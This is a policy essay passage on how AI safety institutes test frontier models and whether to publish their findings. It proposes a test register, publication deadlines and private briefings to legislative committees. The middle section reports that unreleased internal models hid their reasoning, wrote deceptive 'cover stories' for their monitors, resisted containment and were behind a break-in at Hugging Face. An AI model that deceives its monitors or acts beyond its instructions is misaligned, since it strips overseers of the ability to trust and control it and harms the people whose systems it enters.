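Both institutes do best at obtaining information. No ordinary member of the public could run a simulated network attack with a model's filters off. But information serves accountability only if it reaches someone who can impose a sanction. A journalist who exposes conditions in a factory acts as a surrogate by informing readers, who can then boycott the brand. An institute that keeps its findings to itself gathers information in the public's place but gives it to no one who can impose a sanction. It needs either to publish the findings or to pass them to officials who will act on them. The Fable 5 order shows that officials can act, but it reportedly followed a tip from Amazon rather than a government test.

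Rubenstein herself considered surrogate accountability usually inferior to ordinary accountability. One reason, as Dania explains, is that the people represented cannot punish the surrogate if it neglects them. Another is that the surrogate may want something different from what they want. *Accountability-by-proxy in transnational non-state governance* (Koenig-Archibugi and Macdonald, 2013) studied schemes in which consumers and activists held decision makers to account on behalf of workers in poorer countries, and in some cases the workers did not appear to welcome the results. British customers had a comparable experience in June 2026, when they lost access to Fable 5 because of an American measure meant to protect the United States.

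The comparison with exploited workers fails in one important respect, because most people in Britain and the United States are not powerless. They can vote, sue, organise and buy something else. The main thing they lack is information about the models. A surrogate that withholds its conclusions helps keep them in the weak position that is supposed to justify having one. Dania argues that surrogates should strengthen the people they replace, with the aim of becoming unnecessary. The UK institute's named reports do some of this, unlike the confidential American reviews.

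### Dangerous details and plain conclusions

Most disputes about publication are easier to resolve when hazardous details are separated from conclusions. Hazardous details include working attack prompts, exploit code, unfixed flaws and the exact test questions. Conclusions cover what a model could do, how well its safeguards held, whether the company fixed the problem and how confident the testers are.

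People who want to protect themselves are the most likely to need hazardous detail, such as which line of code is faulty, and an institute can give it to them privately. It can replace public disclosure almost completely for this purpose, provided it can reach everyone at risk. It can't privately warn a hospital it doesn't know about, so it also needs to give the public general advice, like that accompanying the Mythos Preview results.

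To decide whether to accept a risk, people need timely conclusions about a named model, but they rarely need to see an attack prompt. An institute can inform this decision but has no standing to make it for everyone, and briefing a minister in confidence does not inform anyone else.

Holding a company to account sometimes requires both the conclusions and the evidence behind them. A court or an inquiry can examine hazardous evidence in private if somebody has kept it. The institutes could keep a record of it, much as California requires developers to retain the full text of documents they redact. But a record helps only if an injured customer can find out that it exists.

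A few test findings would be dangerous to publish. If testers learned that a model whose weights anyone can download gives expert help with a pathogen, naming it would direct attackers to a tool nobody could recall. Disclosing a universal jailbreak in a product on sale would also be dangerous, but only until the company fixed it. These cases justify delaying publication, and perhaps occasionally withholding a finding permanently, but they don't justify concealing whether or when an institute tested a model.

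### Models that never go on sale

All of this depends on a company eventually releasing its model. The public terms of the access agreements include little about models that stay inside the company, and these models now matter a great deal.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic described an internal model, "Model 2", which appeared to be more powerful than Mythos 5 and which it had no plans to release. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff were using both models "heavily" for coding, work by agents and generating data. Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in capability. Without a launch to prompt a system card or an institute's report, the public heard of the model because Anthropic chose to mention it.

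*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They said that by November many employees at both companies no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, and that these models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Researchers told Mills that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a deceptive "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to stop releasing frontier models and keep them for internal use, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

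Keeping a model internal protects the public from misuse by customers. It protects much less against theft or a model that acts outside its instructions. Unreleased models were responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face, and the people whose systems they entered had never agreed to use them. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that, according to one person familiar with the matter, this incident started a broader shift in how the labs thought about safety as they scaled up. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." OpenAI told her it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Slower releases would not in themselves limit what OpenAI's own staff do with a model.

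Pre-deployment testing could make this problem worse. If a release brings government testers, publicity and perhaps an export-control order, a company has more reason to keep its best model internal and sell what the model produces. Mills reports that some people favour a similar arrangement, in which companies offer access through products for business, science and mathematics. Customers would then depend on a system that institutes may never have examined.

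Companies can fairly object that testing every internal model is impractical. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains many exploratory versions it never intends to release, and most are presumably of little interest to outsiders. It would be better for a company to notify an institute when staff start relying on a model for everyday work, or when it gives a model's agents wide access to internal systems. California already requires large developers to send a state office confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use. Neither institute has a comparable right to information, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists controls on internal deployment and training among the ten gaps it identifies.

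The public's need for a stand-in is also greatest with internal models. Nobody outside the developer can rerun a test on Model 2, and because it isn't for sale, customers can't refuse to buy it.

### Designs between secrecy and full disclosure

Governments could fix some of these problems without creating a regulator that licenses models. Four changes would help, though their drawbacks and uses differ.

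A guaranteed right to publish conclusions would let an institute release its main findings over a company's objection. The company would have a fixed period to point out errors and ask the institute to remove hazardous detail, and the institute would disclose that it had removed something. METR's November 2026 terms with Anthropic come close to this. A company could respond by refusing to share its next model, which is a serious risk while access is voluntary. The risk would be smaller if all the leading developers accepted the same clause, or if Parliament passed the October proposal to give the government a legal right to test. A contract with developers would not stop a White House official from ordering the US institute to stay silent, so that institute would also need protection from Congress.

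A public register of tests would be cheaper. For every major model, it would list the institute that tested it, the test dates, the version tested, whether the safeguards were on, and whether the institute retested the model after repairs. Publishing entries on release day would avoid revealing a launch early. The register would have settled the argument over Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and answered the parliamentary question of January 2026 in advance. But people could easily treat a bare list as a badge of approval, so the register should also name the models that an institute did not receive and state where an institute has published no conclusion.

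Fixed publication dates would address delay. An institute might have to publish a two-page summary on the day of release and a full report within 30 days. Testers who receive a model late would have to publish something thin or provisional, and the o1 report shows how errors get into rushed work. The Kimi K3 assessment, which the two institutes published within a week and called preliminary, is a reasonable precedent. An institute could withhold details of an unrepaired flaw, but only until a stated date, as in conventional software security. An internal model has no release date, so its deadlines would have to be counted from the start of heavy use.

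Reports to a legislative committee would suit findings that really are too dangerous to publish. Members could see the evidence in private and question the testers about it. There is demand for this, as congressional staff sought briefings about Mythos in April 2026. The institute would need a duty to appear, because invitations have worked poorly for Parliament. Some of its advice could also go straight to the public. When the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the prime minister on 29 November, Downing Street put the letter online the next day.

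A committee is another stand-in, and most people would still have to trust it. Unlike an institute, though, it has members whom voters can remove, and it doesn't need a developer's goodwill to get its next briefing. It could also tell the public that it had seen something alarming without describing the attack. Of the four changes, the register and the publication dates would most help people decide whether to accept a risk, and neither would require an institute to publish dangerous details. None of the four would let an institute keep a model off the market.
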